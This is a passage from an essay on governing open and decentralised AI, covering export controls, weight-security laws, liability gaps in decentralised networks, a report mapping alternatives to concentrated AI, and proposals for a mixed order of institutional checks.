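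Chinese models matter more to American users of open AI, because most of what businesses spend on open models goes to Chinese ones. In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without banning it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The government had not restricted the models themselves. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

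States are adding their own rules. From January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A duty to protect weights is hard to reconcile with publishing them, so the law's effect on open models may depend on how officials interpret it.

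### Who answers for harm

Suppose a model that a clinic uses through a decentralised network recommends a fatal dose. One company trained the model, a volunteer retrained it, and an anonymous host abroad ran it. Each can blame the others, and the patient's family may find nobody to sue. PYMNTS's *Decentralization Emerges as a Test of Big Tech's AI Power* reports MIT researchers' warning that decentralised AI could create accountability gaps like this.

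Courts have sometimes closed such gaps. In 2023 an American court allowed a regulator to treat Ooki DAO, a trading network governed by token votes, as an association, and ordered the network to pay about $640,000. The following year, another court let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido were partners who could be liable for its conduct. But personal liability could frighten away ordinary members, leaving such networks to people who can afford lawyers.

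A network could instead register as a company with limited liability, or pay victims from a fund without establishing who was at fault. If it earned $50 million a year and put aside 1 percent, the fund would receive $500,000 a year. That could cover small losses but not the damage from an attack on a hospital.

Accountability also makes resistance harder. A court can make someone who runs a network compensate a victim only if it can find that person and compel them to pay. A hostile government that can find the same person could make them shut down the network. Networks that handle medicine or money probably have to accept this risk, but the risk would be harder to justify for a program that people run privately on their own computers.

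Heavy legal duties can favour large companies even when lawmakers want to restrain them. A law that costs every developer $500,000 a year would take 0.005 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the budget of a project that has $1 million. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux may have no user accounts in which to record an age, and they warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in California.

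California then changed the law to exclude distributors whose licences let people copy, share and modify the software. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater thinks open projects' duties should match what they know and control, but does not want to exempt all open projects from regulation. He notes that they need legal and technical experts to win such changes. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations defended open-weight AI in a 2026 public letter, but small projects cannot assume that large companies will always share their interests.

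### What people are already building

The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, maps attempts to disperse AI layer by layer. Published in October 2026, it draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study these alternatives and covers nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI contributed case studies of their own work.

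Vance-Law and Bligen report four findings:

1. AI development does not have to end in concentration.
2. An alternative can succeed without being as capable as the leading models.
3. A few companies still dominate chip-making and the largest training runs, but every other layer has working alternatives.
4. Most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems.

The map is good evidence that people can build alternatives at most layers, but weaker evidence that these will survive, because builders have reasons to describe their own projects favourably and a working system may have few users. The third finding is also a major limitation, because many of the alternatives are likely to need chips from the concentrated layer, and those that use leading open models need a large developer to keep publishing them.

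The second finding holds better for everyday tasks than for contests with a stronger opponent. The fourth could help lawmakers regulate the most dangerous models without burdening every small project. They would still have to decide what to do about open models with strong hacking skills, which belong to both groups.

### A mixed order

Some critics think full decentralisation is the wrong goal. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* responds to activists who want communities to own and govern small AI models. It asks who would belong to each community and how members would stop an organised minority from taking over, since the people who attend meetings are rarely typical of those affected. Somebody would also have to fund the computers, set common standards and settle disputes between communities. The essay argues that communities cannot do this through voluntary agreements, and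 that by using small models they would lose benefits that only large ones can provide.

These criticisms apply less to networks such as Bittensor, which pay for computing through a market. But Bittensor's disputes suggest that such networks still need someone to set rules and settle disagreements.

An essay from the Cosmos Institute prefers a society in which many institutions check the companies that make AI. Doctors would judge medical AI because they see how it performs in practice. A licensing body could refuse to approve a clinic that used an unsafe system, an insurer could charge the clinic more, and a public hospital could refuse to buy the system. Higher authorities would handle problems that no profession can solve, such as protecting the weights of dangerous models. The essay compares this arrangement with irrigation in Valencia, where farmers manage their own canals and a tribunal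 has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries.

A reader of the essay objects that farmers need the water they protect, but a profession may call AI unsafe because the technology threatens members' jobs. Patients, competitors and courts would therefore need ways to challenge professional bodies too.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, design a broader system of checks. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, because others have to adjust to these systems' decisions and cannot easily avoid them. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal rights. Their examples of how each actor can limit the others include the following:

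| | Limits on the state | Limits on companies | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, buying elsewhere | Refusing to use it |
| The state | – | Competition law, taxes, purchasing rules | Bans, export controls, shutdown |
| Companies | Lobbying, ownership of infrastructure | – | Control of training and capabilities |
| AI | Moving faster than regulators, spreading misinformation | Price manipulation, disrupting markets | – |

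The last row describes dangers more than useful checks, since a company's AI can confuse a regulator without protecting the public. The proposal would work better if people could use independent AI systems to examine decisions by the state and companies.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose combining local and central powers over AI. Communities could veto AI in their area, and permission for AI to make certain decisions would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. National bodies could demand evidence from companies, build public AI and keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. The proposal leaves open who should pay when AI causes harm. It also assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little help to people whose government is already free of checks on its power.

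| | Full decentralisation | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | Networks without an owner would have to train them, which none has done at the frontier | Several companies, and perhaps public projects, train them |
| Limits on companies | Users can leave or copy the system | Users can leave, and regulators, insurers and public buyers can intervene |
| Limits on the state | Scattered copies are hard to seize | Courts, legislatures and other countries can resist it |
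| Responsibility for harm | Often unclear | Usually a named company or institution |
| Main weakness | A few members gain control, or the network cannot defend itself | One party or company gains influence over the institutions |

The mixed order is more practical because it does not require volunteers to match the largest companies' spending. It also makes those responsible for harm easier to identify. But its institutions must be independent of one another. If the leaders of a regulator, an auditor and a court all owe their jobs to the same president, the three bodies provide little more protection than one would.

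Private copies of open models would be most valuable if public institutions failed together. These copies would let journalists, opposition parties and local governments keep working without permission from a company or ministry. They would need to be legal and common before such a failure, because a government that had already escaped its other checks would have little reason to allow them.
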